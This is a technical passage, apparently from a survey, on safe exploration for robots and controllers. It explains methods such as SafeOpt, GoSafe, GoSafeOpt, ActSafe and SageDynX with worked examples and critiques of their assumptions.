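Researchers have since extended goal-directed exploration to teams and to continuous systems. In *Near-Optimal Multi-Agent Learning for Safe Coverage Control*, Prajapat, Turchetta and colleagues (2022) study several agents that spread out to cover the most important places without initially knowing how important or how safe each place is. Finding the best positions is NP-hard even when both are known. Their algorithm, SafeMaC, provably reaches near-optimal coverage in finite time while keeping the agents safe.

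*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) applies the two-set idea to systems with continuous motion. The agent picks the best goal in the optimistic set and, if it can't yet go there safely, heads for the closest safe location. It switches to another goal only when no safe path to the first and back can exist, and it stops exploring once it has met its objective.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) builds on GoOSE to handle random transitions, such as when a robot can skid on sand or push an object in an unexpected direction. The robot knows the probability of each outcome but not which states are safe. As in GoOSE, an outside method proposes the targets. The version for finitely many states adapts SafeMDP's tests for safety, arrival and return to random moves. A planned route is not enough, because a skid could take the robot off it.

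Other recent methods still explore fully before they pursue reward. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this over a set of target returns for a policy instead of a map of physical states, so full exploration is much less of a burden if the set is small.

CoLSAFE-MDP, the 2026 algorithm from Murali and colleagues, explores the physical states fully before it pursues reward. It looks for permitted states with a move into the optimistic set, and when none are left, it keeps measuring until its uncertainty is low throughout the permitted set. Its main advantage is that it needs less computation. It estimates q at each state from a weighted average of nearby measurements, and the computation per update doesn't grow with the amount of data, whereas for a standard Gaussian process it grows with the cube of that amount. Murali and colleagues report that it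 found nearly three times as many safe states as a Gaussian process method in a fraction of the time, with no safety violations.

If the faster estimator averages measurements within a distance λ, its confidence interval always extends at least Lλ on either side of the estimate, however many measurements the agent takes. With L = 0.5 and λ equal to one square, that is 0.5, as much as the rover in the example needs to certify a neighbouring square. A smaller λ eventually gives tighter intervals, but each measurement then informs fewer states. Faster computation also doesn't shorten the drive to each measurement, so a rover with one rock to sample would still have a reason to let the goal guide its exploration.

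## Can the state be removed by optimising a controller's settings?

A rover has to plan its route because each query starts where the last one ended. Engineers who tune robots usually avoid this by treating a whole run of a task, called an *episode*, as one query. They fix a controller's settings, let the robot carry out the task, score the run with one number and return the robot to the start before trying other settings. The robot still passes through hundreds of states in each episode, but Bayesian optimisation only has to choose the settings, and all of them are available in every round.

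### From a trajectory to one number

Let θ stand for the settings, such as the gains that determine how strongly a motor reacts to an error. In each time step, the controller π_θ chooses an action from its measurements. If it can measure the full state, an episode follows the rule

sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ), with aₜ = π_θ(sₜ),

from a starting state s₀. At the end, the engineer computes a cost for the whole trajectory:

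J(θ) = cost(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_N)

If s₀, T and the form of the controller are fixed, θ determines the entire trajectory, apart from random disturbances. J is therefore a function of θ alone, and f(θ) = −J(θ) is an ordinary objective for Bayesian optimisation. The disturbances only add noise to measurements of f.

Stenger and colleagues illustrate this with a cart-pole, a pole hinged to a moving cart. The controller has to keep the pole upright while the cart follows a target position that jumps three times. It pushes the cart according to a weighted sum of the state variables. For simplicity, they tune only one of the four weights, between −10 and −2. Each 30-second episode is scored by a cost that combines the errors with the control effort. After three random episodes and about ten chosen ones, the model predicted the best weight accurately, although the scores were very noisy. They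 leave out the equations of motion because the method never uses them.

For a cart without a pole, J is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose the cart starts one metre from its target, an action a moves it by a metres, and the controller sets a = −θs, where s is the cart's position relative to the target. Then sₜ₊₁ = (1 − θ)sₜ. If the cost is the sum of the squared distances over ten steps,

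J(θ) = s₀² · Σₜ (1 − θ)^(2t), summed over t = 1, …, 10.

| Setting θ | Positions after steps 1, 2 and 3 (m) | Cost J(θ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80, 0.64, 0.51 | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.50, 0.25, −0.13 | 0.33 |
| 2.2 | −1.20, 1.44, −1.73 | 122 |

Bayesian optimisation uses the first and last columns and ignores the one in the middle.

### What the controller takes over

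The same approach works on the five rooms, where a rule that compared only the next step's rewards never left room 1. Here the controller walks to room θ and stays there. Over four steps, the total rewards for θ = 1 to 5 are 4, 0, 0, 0 and 10. Bayesian optimisation can try θ = 5 in any round and get the full reward of 10 without planning a route, because the controller already handles the moves between rooms.

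Stenger and colleagues call controller tuning a special case of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards how to act. General reinforcement learning is difficult partly because each action affects later states and the policy may have millions of parameters. An established controller already handles the dynamics and usually leaves fewer than ten parameters to tune. Stenger and colleagues argue that tens of experiments may then be enough, whereas deep reinforcement learning typically needs millions of interactions.

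The method also does not need the Markov property, so the next measurement can depend on the distant past and the controller can have its own memory. Engineers can tune a controller whose inner workings the manufacturer keeps secret, if they can adjust some of its settings and measure the result.

However, the controller's form limits how well the system can perform. If the engineer in the five-room example had allowed only targets up to room 4, the best possible total would be 4. Similarly, a controller whose action is proportional to the error must react twice as strongly to a two-metre error as to a one-metre error, even if some other response would work better. More data can't remove this limit, and designing a better form takes expertise.

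### Safe tuning of a quadrotor

Berkenkamp and colleagues were the first to apply SafeOpt to controller tuning on a real robot. They used a small commercial quadrotor, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, and tuned its position control in one horizontal direction, while separate controllers handled the rest. The controller set the desired pitch angle as

u = k₁ · (position − target) + k₂ · velocity,

and an onboard controller with unknown workings carried out the command. The settings were the two gains, θ = (k₁, k₂).

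In each episode, the target moved by one metre and the quadrotor had five seconds to respond. The score penalised errors in position, speed and pitch, as well as control effort. Safety meant keeping this score above a threshold related to the initial controller's score, so q and f were the same function. (Taken literally, the paper's formula puts the initial controller slightly below the threshold. The text makes clear that the initial controller should have some margin, since otherwise SafeOpt could not certify anything near it.)

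The search used the version of SafeOpt without a Lipschitz constant, with β = 2, on a grid of 10,000 combinations of the two gains, each between −0.6 and 0.1. It started from a stable but poor controller at (−0.4, −0.4). It first tried nearby settings, then spread out to enlarge the safe set, and finally concentrated on the best area.

After 30 experiments, or 150 seconds of scored flight, the quadrotor had a fast, smooth response, and none of the settings tried had fallen below the threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started at (0.1, 0.1), where the model was most uncertain, and those settings make the controller unstable. The flight results are good evidence that the method can work on real hardware, but they come from one vehicle and a simple manoeuvre with two gains.

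### How often do engineers use safe variants?

Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 papers, published up to 2025, that used Bayesian optimisation to tune controllers directly on hardware. They searched leading robotics and control venues and added some papers from elsewhere. The applications include walking robots, prosthetic legs, racing cars and particle accelerators.

| Problem solved | Papers |
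|---|---|
| Basic method, no extensions | 57 |
| Safe exploration | 16 |
| Unknown constraints, violations allowed during the search | 10 |
| Settings that depend on a context | 9 |
| Several objectives | 7 |
| Episodes that may crash and return no score | 5 |

Only about one paper in seven used a safe variant. Cross-checking the review's lists shows safe variants in five of the 11 papers on industrial systems, but in only six of the 26 on laboratory demonstrators. The numbers are small, but the difference is plausible because a failure is probably more expensive in a factory than on a laboratory pendulum.

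The review shows that the approach is popular and works in many applications. It can't show how often tuning fails, because researchers are less likely to publish failed attempts. Most of the papers also tuned fewer than ten settings. The quadrotor's grid had 100 values for each of two gains, and a grid for six gains at the same resolution would have a trillion combinations.

### Every episode needs a comparable start

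The cost J depends on the starting state s₀ as well as the controller's settings θ, unless s₀ is always the same. In the cart example, starting two metres away instead of one quadruples the cost for every θ.

Without a reset, the state would matter again because each episode would start where the previous one ended. If the cart used θ = 2.2 for ten steps, it would end 6.2 metres from the target. An episode with θ = 0.5 starting there would score 12.8 instead of 0.33. After an episode with θ = 1, the cart would be exactly on target, and even the unstable θ = 2.2 would then score a perfect 0. Each score would depend on the setting tried before it, so the queries would no longer measure a fixed function.

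Resets are rarely exact. On the quadrotor, the state measurements were accurate, and most of the noise in the scores came from small differences in the starting position. Berkenkamp and colleagues included these differences in the noise variance. This is reasonable if the differences are small and random, but not if testing one setting tends to leave the robot in a worse starting position for the next.

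J can also change when the reset is perfect. In *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025), several agents tune their controllers at the same time and share one reward. Each agent has access only to its own settings and those of its neighbours, so the reward can differ between episodes even when those settings stay the same. In a three-agent example without communication, one agent kept its settings fixed while the other two tuned theirs. The reward for the fixed settings changed slowly at first, abruptly around the middle of the run, and slowly again at the end.

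Tokmak and colleagues add the episode number as an extra input to each agent's Gaussian process, with a kernel that allows faster changes in the middle episodes. Each agent then uses a version of SafeOpt on its own time-varying function. They tested this only in simulation, including on a convoy of vehicles.

### What one number leaves out

A safe query now has to stay safe for the whole episode. The natural way to write this is to take the lowest value along the trajectory:

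q(θ) = the minimum of q̄(sₜ) over all times t,

where q̄ is the safety of a single state, such as the distance to a wall. The condition q(θ) ≥ h then covers every state the system passes through.

A limit on the total cost is weaker. If the cost adds up squared errors, 100 steps with an error of 0.1 metres give the same total as one step with an error of a metre, even though the first is a slight wobble and the second could be a collision. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a limit on total cost for the quadrotor, arguing that unstable controllers usually score much worse if the episode is long enough.

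Even with a good definition of q, the reduction discards most of what the sensors record. A quadrotor episode had 350 time steps and four state variables, so about 1,400 values were reduced to a single score. In the cart example, suppose the engineer knows that the cart's movement is proportional to the action but doesn't know the factor. One step with θ = 0.5 moves the cart from 1 metre to 0.5 metres, which reveals the factor and shows that θ = 1 is best. The score of 0.33 reveals much less, because θ = 1.5 would have given the same score.

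The reduction also removes the chance to intervene during an episode. Suppose there is a wall 1.5 metres from the target on each side. With θ = 2.2, the cart would hit a wall on its third step, so SafeOpt must never try this setting. But an operator watching the cart could switch to θ = 0.5 after the first step, when the cart is at −1.2 metres. The cart would then move to −0.6 and −0.3, and the episode would end safely. Some tuning methods do monitor the episode to save time. Stenger and colleagues describe *early stopping*, which ends an episode once the controller is clearly performing badly, for instance because the system oscillates.

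### GoSafe: trying uncertain settings with a backup ready

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) searches beyond the region that SafeOpt can certify. It can try an uncertified setting on the far side of an unsafe gap because it can intervene during the episode by switching to a safe controller.

To know when a switch will work, GoSafe certifies pairs (θ, s), meaning that setting θ is safe if it takes over in state s. The Gaussian process therefore has the settings and the starting state as inputs. Apart from a small allowance for the grid of states, a new pair (θ′, s′) is certified safe if some certified pair (θ, s) satisfies

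l(θ, s) − L_θ · d(θ, θ′) − L_s · d(s, s′) ≥ h,

where L_θ and L_s limit how quickly safety can change with the setting and the state.

The search has three stages:

1. Run SafeOpt from the normal starting state.
2. Try certified pairs with other starting states, to learn where each backup controller works.
3. Try an uncertified setting from a certified starting state, and monitor the trajectory. If the state reaches the border of the region where a backup is available, switch to the backup.

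If an episode in stage 3 finishes without a switch, its setting was safe. GoSafe adds it to the safe set and returns to stage 1 to explore the settings around it. If a switch was necessary, GoSafe puts the setting aside but may try it again once it has found more backups, because an interrupted episode doesn't prove that the setting was unsafe.

The switch works because of the Markov property. Once the backup takes over in state s, the rest of the trajectory depends only on s and the backup, not on the risky setting that led there. GoSafe therefore loses one advantage of treating the system as a black box, and it also has to measure the state.

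Baumann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no episode violates the constraint. The theorem assumes a norm bound, a safe seed, known Lipschitz constants and continuous monitoring. GoSafe also finds the best setting overall, to within ε, if that setting's trajectory stays inside the largest region of states for which GoSafe can learn backups. If the best setting takes the robot outside that region, even briefly, GoSafe always interrupts it.

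In a test on a Furuta pendulum, which balances a pole on the end of a rotating arm, GoSafe tuned two gains without letting the pole fall. Stage 1 took 20 episodes and stage 2 took 100. Most episodes in stage 3 ended early with a switch to the backup, but GoSafe eventually found a second safe region, which contained a slightly better controller than the first.

A constrained version of expected improvement, which permits failures, found a similar controller in 28 episodes in one run and 18 in another, with ten and seven failures respectively. GoSafe avoided the failures but needed many more episodes. The episode counts don't isolate the effect of avoiding failures, because the constrained method's model also used a length scale ten times as long, which allowed faster exploration. The experiment also departed from the theorem by measuring the state only 50 times a second, with an extra safety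 margin.

### GoSafeOpt: learning backups from every safe episode

Stage 2 is GoSafe's weak point because it requires the operator to start the system in many different states and searches a grid over both settings and states. With 20 values for each of six state variables, the grid would have 64 million states before counting any settings. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) removes this stage by collecting backups from episodes that the algorithm runs anyway.

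If an episode with setting θ is safe from start to finish and passes through state s, the part of the trajectory after s is safe too. By the Markov property, θ would also be safe if it took over at s after another controller had brought the system there. GoSafeOpt therefore stores every measured state of a safe episode together with the setting used. One episode can provide hundreds of backups without needing special starting states.

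When GoSafeOpt tries an uncertified setting, it compares each measured state s with the stored pairs. It lets the episode continue if some stored pair (θ_b, s_b) satisfies

l(θ_b) − h ≥ L_s · (d(s, s_b) + Ξ),

where Ξ is the furthest the state can move between two measurements. Otherwise it switches to the backup with the largest remaining margin.

Suppose a stored backup has a margin l(θ_b) − h of 1, L_s is 2 per metre and Ξ is 0.1 metres. The episode can continue as long as the state is within 0.4 metres of s_b. By the next measurement, the state can be at most 0.5 metres away. The backup is still safe there, because the margin can shrink by at most 2 × 0.5 = 1. Without Ξ in the formula, the state could move more than 0.5 metres away before the next measurement.

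This only works if safety depends on the worst single state. If the constraint were a total energy budget of 10, the risky setting could use 6 before the switch and the backup another 6, so the episode would use 12 even though each part stayed within the budget.

Under these conditions, every episode is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. GoSafeOpt can cross a gap between safe settings because two very different settings may take the system through similar states. However, it interrupts any setting that takes the system far from every stored state. The proof that GoSafeOpt finds the best safe setting therefore assumes that the best safe setting eventually becomes discoverable during the search.

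Sukhija and colleagues tested the method on a Franka Emika Panda robot arm. They compared it with SafeOpt on the first task and with SafeOptSwarm, a version for more settings, on the others:

| Task | Settings | Runs × episodes | Safe episodes, GoSafeOpt | Safe episodes, SafeOpt or SafeOptSwarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position (simulated) | 2 | 20 × 200 | 99.9% | 100% |
| Follow a path (simulated) | 4 | 20 × 200 | 100% | 100% |
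| Follow a path near a wall (real arm) | 3 | 3 × 50 | 100% | 100% |

GoSafeOpt found considerably better controllers on all three tasks. The first task gives the clearest evidence for the mechanism, because a grid search in simulation had shown a separate safe region. GoSafeOpt reached that region and came within 0.007 of the grid search's best score, while SafeOpt never reached it and barely improved on its seed. GoSafeOpt's failures, about four in 4,000 episodes, happened during ordinary SafeOpt steps inside certified regions, so the backups did not cause them.

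On the simulated path task, constrained expected improvement performed about as well as GoSafeOpt but averaged more than 15 unsafe episodes, while GoSafeOpt had none. On the real arm, GoSafeOpt's controller followed the path better than the manufacturer's. Two of its three settings were at the upper limit of the allowed range, so better settings may lie outside it. Sukhija and colleagues could not show that the real task had separate safe regions, and they used the simulator to choose many of the model's parameters. They also describe a faster backup test that keeps the safety guarantee but not the guarantee of finding the best setting.

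Settings that perform well are often close to the safety threshold. In a similar two-setting task on a simulated Franka arm, *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) found that the settings with the highest rewards had low values of the safety function. A backup makes such settings less risky to try, but switching to it works only if its own margin is large enough.

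GoSafeOpt still starts each episode from the same known state. Sukhija and colleagues suggest treating a varying start as a context, but the seed must then be safe from every possible start. A backup can steer the arm away from the wall, but the arm still has to return to its starting position before the next trial. An agent that can't be reset has to learn from one continuous trajectory.

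## What if the agent does not know how its actions change the state?

SafeMDP and GoOSE are given the transition function T and learn the safety function q. A drone in a warehouse often has the opposite problem. Its map shows the walls, so it knows q, but it doesn't know exactly how its propellers will move it when it carries a new load. It has to learn T in flight without hitting anything.

An agent that doesn't know T can't be sure of reaching the state it wants to measure, or of returning home, because it can't predict exactly where its moves will lead.

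Every move is now a query, because when the agent takes action a in state s, it observes the next state and so gets a noisy measurement of T(s, a). The usual model of T has one Gaussian process for each component of the state, such as height or speed, with the state and action as inputs.

### How errors grow along a trajectory

Suppose the model's prediction is off by at most e after a single step. Let L now limit how far T can pull two states apart, so that two copies of the system that start a distance d apart and follow the same policy are at most L · d apart one step later. (In the certificates for q, L limited how fast q could change.)

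Let dᵢ be the distance between the predicted and the actual state after i steps. The next gap consists of the old gap, stretched by at most L, and a new error of at most e:

dᵢ₊₁ ≤ L · dᵢ + e

Since both trajectories start in the same state, this gives

dₙ ≤ e · (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

The table shows the sum in brackets:

| L | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
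| 1.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 15.9 | 57.3 |
| 1.2 | 7.4 | 26.0 | 186.7 |

An error of one centimetre per step can grow to 57 centimetres over 20 steps if L = 1.1, and to 1.87 metres if L = 1.2. To keep the final error below 10 centimetres with L = 1.2, the model would have to be accurate to about half a millimetre per step. These figures are for the worst case, in which every error is in the same direction and the system amplifies the accumulated error as much as L allows at every step.

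Feedback helps because L describes the system together with its controller, and a controller that corrects deviations can bring L below 1. The sum then never exceeds 1/(1 − L), which is 10 for L = 0.9. Replanning also helps, because an agent that observes its state after five steps starts again with no error. But before its first step, the agent still needs to know that the whole plan is safe, including the way back.

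The model's error e is usually larger in states the agent hasn't visited, and a small drift can take the agent there. If the model's uncertainty rises by at most L_w per unit of distance, L + L_w replaces L in the sum. With L = 1.1 and L_w = 0.1, the factor over 20 steps is 187 instead of 57.

### Earlier methods and what they assume

An agent can limit the damage by staying where the system is stable. *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta et al., 2017) takes this approach. This kind of stability proof uses a Lyapunov function V(s), which measures how far the system is from its resting point. If V falls at every step from every state where V ≤ c, a system that starts in that region never leaves it.

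Suppose an action a now moves the cart from the previous section by g · a metres, and the agent knows only that g is between 0.8 and 1.2. With the controller a = −θs, the next position is (1 − gθ)s, and V = s² is a natural choice. If θ = 1, each step shrinks V to at most 4% of its previous value for every possible g, so the agent can certify this controller. It can't certify θ = 1.8, because V would grow if g were 1.2. If g is really 1, this second controller is also stable, and the agent can certify it once its data narrow the range of g to between 0.95 and 1.05.

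According to *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), the 2017 method has strong guarantees but assumes access to a generative simulator, which returns a transition from any state the learner asks about. An agent that has to travel to each state cannot sample transitions this way.

*Learning-Based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) drops this assumption. In model predictive control, the agent plans several steps ahead, carries out the start of the plan and plans again. To stay safe, it predicts the range of states it could reach and requires each plan to end in a known safe region. If it later finds no better plan, it can finish the old one. But Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* that such methods generally don't guarantee that the agent learns T well enough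 to perform well.

ActSafe does guarantee a near-optimal policy after a finite number of episodes. It starts from a safe seed of policies and knows the reward and cost of every state and action, but not T. For a given policy, it computes the highest expected cost under any transition function that fits the data. It then certifies another policy π if some certified policy π′ satisfies

highest expected cost of π′ + D(π, π′) ≤ d,

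where d is the permitted cost per episode and D limits how much the costs of the two policies can differ. For a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe runs whichever certified policy promises to pass through the most uncertain states. After that, it maximises reward.

The definition of D makes the certificates very conservative. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each with a cost of at most 1, and two policies differ by 0.001 in every action. If all Lipschitz constants are 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, D is about 100, the maximum possible cost of an episode. The theory can therefore certify only policies that are almost identical to a known one. For harder tasks, such as control from camera images, As and colleagues use a practical variant, which they report significantly reduces constraint violations but does not eliminate them.

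ActSafe also limits the expected cost of an episode, not what happens in each state. If a collision has a cost of 1 and d = 0.1, a policy that crashes in one episode out of ten meets the constraint. Finally, ActSafe needs a reset after each episode.

*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, the 2024 extension of optimistic and pessimistic sets to continuous motion, needs no resets. However, it learns only the constraints, and it has to know T exactly to steer the agent to the places it wants to measure. SageDynX, the algorithm by Prajapat and colleagues, removes this requirement:

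| Method | Knows in advance | Learns | Guarantees | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability-based learning (2017) | a safe seed | T | stability while learning | needs transitions from any state on request |
| Predictive control (2018) | a safe region where plans can end | T | safety while learning | may never perform well |
| ActSafe (2024) | safe policies, rewards and costs | T | expected cost within its limit, near-optimal policy | needs resets |
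| Constraint exploration (2024) | T | q | safety in every state, full exploration | needs an exact T |
| SageDynX (2025) | q, rewards and a controllable safe set | T | safety in every state, near-optimal policy | needs a known limit on the noise |

### Safe under every plausible model, informative under one

Prajapat and colleagues model the next state as T(s, a) plus noise of at most ρ, where T is unknown. They keep every transition function that fits the data. A function T′ belongs to this *plausible set* if, for every state s and action a, each component of T′(s, a) lies between the bounds l and u. They use the tightest bounds so far, so new data can only shrink the set.

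Each exploration plan has to meet two conditions:

- Under every plausible function and all noise up to ρ, the agent satisfies the constraints at every step and ends in a known safe set.
- Under at least one plausible function, the agent passes through a state and action where the width u − l is at least ε_d.

All the trajectories the agent might follow have to avoid the walls, but only one of them has to lead somewhere informative.

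Suppose the cart's rail ends three metres from the centre on each side, and the safe set is everything within one metre of the centre. The agent again knows only that g is between 0.8 and 1.2. It could plan to start at the centre, take the action 2.5, and then return with the action −s. The first move would end between 2.0 and 3.0 metres from the centre, which is still on the rail, and the second would end within 0.6 metres of the centre. An action of 3 would be safe if g were 1, but the agent can't try it yet because the cart would end at 3.6 metres if g were 1.2.

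Under the most optimistic function, with g = 1.2, the action 2.5 takes the cart to the end of the rail. With the true g = 1, the cart stops half a metre short. Ignoring noise, the agent can work out g from where the cart stopped, and it then knows that the action 3 is safe.

A more cautious planner might require its actions to yield information under every plausible function. Soloperto and colleagues' 2023 method does this, but Prajapat and colleagues point out that the more uncertain the system is, the less information such a planner can guarantee.

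### Why a missed target still gives information

In general, either the agent ends up close to the informative state it was aiming for, or it strays far from the prediction, which means the model was wrong somewhere along the route. Prajapat and colleagues turn this into a proof by contradiction.

Let G be the sum of (L + L_w)ⁱ over the steps of the plan, and set

ε_d = ε_c + L_w · G · (ε_c + ρ).

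The agent must visit at least one point where the uncertainty is ε_c or more. If the uncertainty were below ε_c at every point it visited, the actual and predicted trajectories would stay within G · (ε_c + ρ) of each other. Uncertainty changes by at most L_w per unit of distance, so it would then be below ε_d at every predicted point. But the planner chose the route because the uncertainty was at least ε_d at one predicted point.

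To be sure of finding a small uncertainty, the planner has to aim for a much larger one. With L = 1.1, L_w = 0.1, no noise and 20 steps, it has to aim for an uncertainty of 19.7 millimetres to be sure of finding one of 1 millimetre. With 31 steps, it has to aim for 143 millimetres.

### Pursuing reward without returning home

An agent could explore until no plan meets both conditions and then maximise its reward. SageDynX instead learns T only where this could affect the reward, much as GoOSE does for q. It repeats these steps:

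1. Find the highest reward possible under any plausible function, from any starting state in the safe set, while keeping a margin ε from every limit.
2. Find the policy with the highest guaranteed reward among those that are safe under every plausible function. This calculation subtracts a penalty for uncertainty along the route.
3. If the two rewards are close enough, return to the safe set, use the policy from step 2 and stop exploring.
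4. Otherwise, find an exploration plan that meets the two conditions, preferably one close to the route from step 1.
5. Follow the plan until it has produced an informative measurement, update the model, and replan from the current state.

If step 4 finds nothing informative within reach, the agent follows its previous plan back to the safe set and tries again from there. Prajapat and colleagues say this typically doesn't happen in practice.

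The agent can replan partway through a plan because it always has a plan that returns it to the safe set. Suppose it has a 31-step plan and stops to replan after five steps. The remaining 26 steps lead to the safe set under every function that was plausible before. This is still true when the agent replans, because the new plausible set contains only functions from the old one. Once the agent reaches the safe set, a known controller can keep it there for five more steps. The agent therefore has a valid 31-step plan before it looks for a better one. GoSafe and GoSafeOpt also rely on a backup during an episode, but they need a reset before the next one.

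### The two theorems and their assumptions

The first theorem, which covers full exploration, assumes a known norm bound B for each component of T, a known limit ρ on the noise, and Lipschitz constants for T, the policies and the model's uncertainty. Information must also accumulate slowly enough for β²γ to grow more slowly than the number of plans, as it does for the usual kernels on a bounded domain.

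The strongest assumption concerns the safe set:

- A known controller keeps the agent inside it, with a margin of ε, under every plausible function and all noise up to ρ.
- Under every plausible function, and ignoring noise, the agent can get from any state in the set to any other within a fixed number of steps without leaving it.
- The set never shrinks as the agent learns.

For a drone, such a set might contain states in which it is almost hovering. This requires much more than a single safe state, because the agent must already be able to control itself throughout the set. But it can then start a new plan from wherever the last one ended.

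With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent then satisfies the constraints at all times, and exploration ends after at most n plans, where n is the largest whole number for which

n / (β²γ) ≤ C / ε_c², with C = 8N / ln(1 + N/λ).

Here N is the number of steps in a plan and λ describes the noise variance. When exploration ends, the agent can certify every policy that is safe with a margin of ε, up to a few extra steps for moving within the safe set. As with SafeOpt, this includes only policies that are connected to an already certified policy by a continuous series of safe policies.

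The second theorem, about SageDynX, makes the same assumptions and also requires that the agent already knows T to within ε_c inside the safe set. The safety guarantee and the limit on the number of plans stay the same, and the final policy's expected reward is within a constant times ε of the best available. Safety holds for as long as the agent runs, but rewards are compared only over the finite planning horizon.

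The margin ε has to cover the growth of errors. Without noise, the proof requires ε to be more than 4 · G · ε_d, or larger still if the policies react strongly to small changes of state. With the numbers from the 20-step example and ε_c = 1 millimetre, that is 14.7 metres, so the theorem would not cover policies that come within 14.7 metres of a wall. Reducing the margin to 10 centimetres would require an ε_c of about 0.007 millimetres and raise the limit on the number of plans by a factor of more than 20,000. Noise also sets a minimum margin that more data cannot reduce. With the same constants, noise of up to 0.1 millimetres per step requires a margin of about 1.4 metres. These figures are far smaller if L + L_w is below 1, so a controller with good feedback matters for the theory as well as for the flight.

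Prajapat and colleagues also ask whether a better algorithm could learn much faster. If the next state depends only on the action, and the reward is the next state, then learning T is an ordinary bandit problem. Any lower limit on the number of measurements for bandits therefore applies here too. With a squared-exponential kernel and m state components, the limit is of order (1/ε²)(ln(1/ε))^(m/2), while SageDynX needs at most order (1/ε²)(ln(1/ε))^(2m). They describe this as a match up to logarithmic factors, but for m = 4 and ε = 0.01, the two expressions differ by a factor of about 9,500. The gap is wider for Matérn kernels.

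### Racing a car and flying a drone

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX in simulation. A car had to follow a line around a track without leaving it, and a drone had to trace a heart shape while a constant wind pushed it off course. In each case the model started with a coarse grid of data and learned the rest online.

| | Car | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| State components | 4 | 6 |
| Measurements before the start | 64 | 256 |
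| Length of each plan | 31 steps (1.9 s) | 31 steps (3.1 s) |
| Replanning | every step | every second step |
| Exploration phase of the two-stage method | 1,000 steps | 500 steps |

They compared SageDynX with a planner that never updates its model and with a two-stage method that explores before pursuing the task. Regret was the distance, summed over time, from the path of an agent that knew T exactly. Averaged over ten runs, SageDynX's regret was about a tenth of the others' in both tasks. It drifted off the ideal path while it gathered data, then closed in on it. The planner without learning never caught up. SageDynX did not violate any constraint in either task. Computing a control sequence for the car took 32 milliseconds on average, about half the 60 milliseconds between steps.

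These results are good evidence that an agent can learn T while doing its task, and that a separate exploration phase adds a lot of regret. They are weaker evidence of how SageDynX compares with rival methods. The two-stage method resembles ActSafe without resets, but its regret depends heavily on the length of its exploration phase, which the experimenters chose.

The software also checked each plan against only 15 functions drawn at random from the model, not the whole plausible set. If a plan were unsafe under 10% of the functions the model might produce, 15 draws would miss the danger about one time in five. Existing theory gives the extra margin required for a given number of draws, but the experiments omitted this margin and used a number of draws tuned until the results looked right. The plans were also fixed sequences of actions instead of feedback policies, so nothing within a plan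 limited how errors grew.

### When the noise is unknown too

A drone in turbulent air may not know the limit ρ, and the turbulence may vary in strength from place to place. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) studies systems in which both the average motion and the random disturbances are unknown.

Their method takes the settings θ of a controller and a time t as inputs and predicts the whole probability distribution of the state at that time. Because it doesn't predict one step at a time, one-step errors can't compound. To collect data for one input, it runs the controller several times from the same starting distribution and records where the system ends up. The same data train two more models, one for the probability that the state is safe and one for the probability that it allows a reset. Among the inputs whose lower confidence bounds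 on both probabilities are high enough, the method then tries the most uncertain one. It stops when the remaining uncertainty is small.

This method is close to SafeOpt for controller settings, but it learns when a reset is possible instead of assuming one. A batch reactor, for example, may allow a reset only before an irreversible reaction starts. The method needs at least one control that is safe and one that leads to a reset, smooth dynamics, and upper limits on the norms of the safety and reset functions. It makes weaker assumptions about noise than SageDynX but lacks SageDynX's main advantage, the ability to learn from a single continuous trajectory.

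Its safety requirement is also weaker than it may sound, because Brogat-Motte and colleagues define the safety of a run as the lowest probability of being safe at any one moment. Suppose a drone has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe at each of 20 moments. Its safety level is 99%, but it has an 18% chance of at least one violation during the run. SageDynX's δ, by contrast, covers the entire run.

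### When the agent can't see the state

SageDynX also assumes that the agent can measure every component of its state. In a vertical farm, where tomatoes grow indoors in stacked layers, cameras can estimate the weight of the plants but not how close they are to ageing. The operator has to estimate the hidden state and the unknown dynamics together, because an error in one can look like an error in the other.

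In *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems from Input-Output Data*, Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues (2026) start from a crop model with a known form and unknown parameters. They use a sampling method called particle Markov chain Monte Carlo to draw many combinations of parameters and past states that fit the measurements. Adding random future noise to each combination gives a possible future. They compute a plan from one set of futures and test it on a fresh set.

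The certificate comes from counting failures. If a plan succeeds in all K independent test futures, the highest failure probability p still compatible with this result satisfies

(1 − p)^K = c,

where c is the accepted chance that the certificate is wrong. With K = 200 and c = 0.001, p is 3.4%. A similar formula covers plans that fail in some of the futures. If a plan fails too often, the method gives more weight to avoiding failure and tries again, with a smaller c for each attempt to allow for the repeated tests.

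In 200 simulated runs, the farm had to reach a target yield on day 100, and the planner took over on day 75. The permitted risk of missing the target was 5%. Each test used 5,000 futures, of which roughly 195 could fail.

| Planner | Runs with a plan | Missed the target |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 155 of 200 | 0 of 155 |
| Ignores the remaining uncertainty | 191 of 200 | 119 of 191 |
| Ignores the measurements | 0 of 200 | – |

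A planner that ignored uncertainty and relied on the best estimate missed the target 62% of the time. The certified plans cost 24% more than those of a planner with perfect knowledge, but replanning every five days reduced the excess to 14%. The simulation was favourable to the method because it drew the true crop from the prior that the method assumed.

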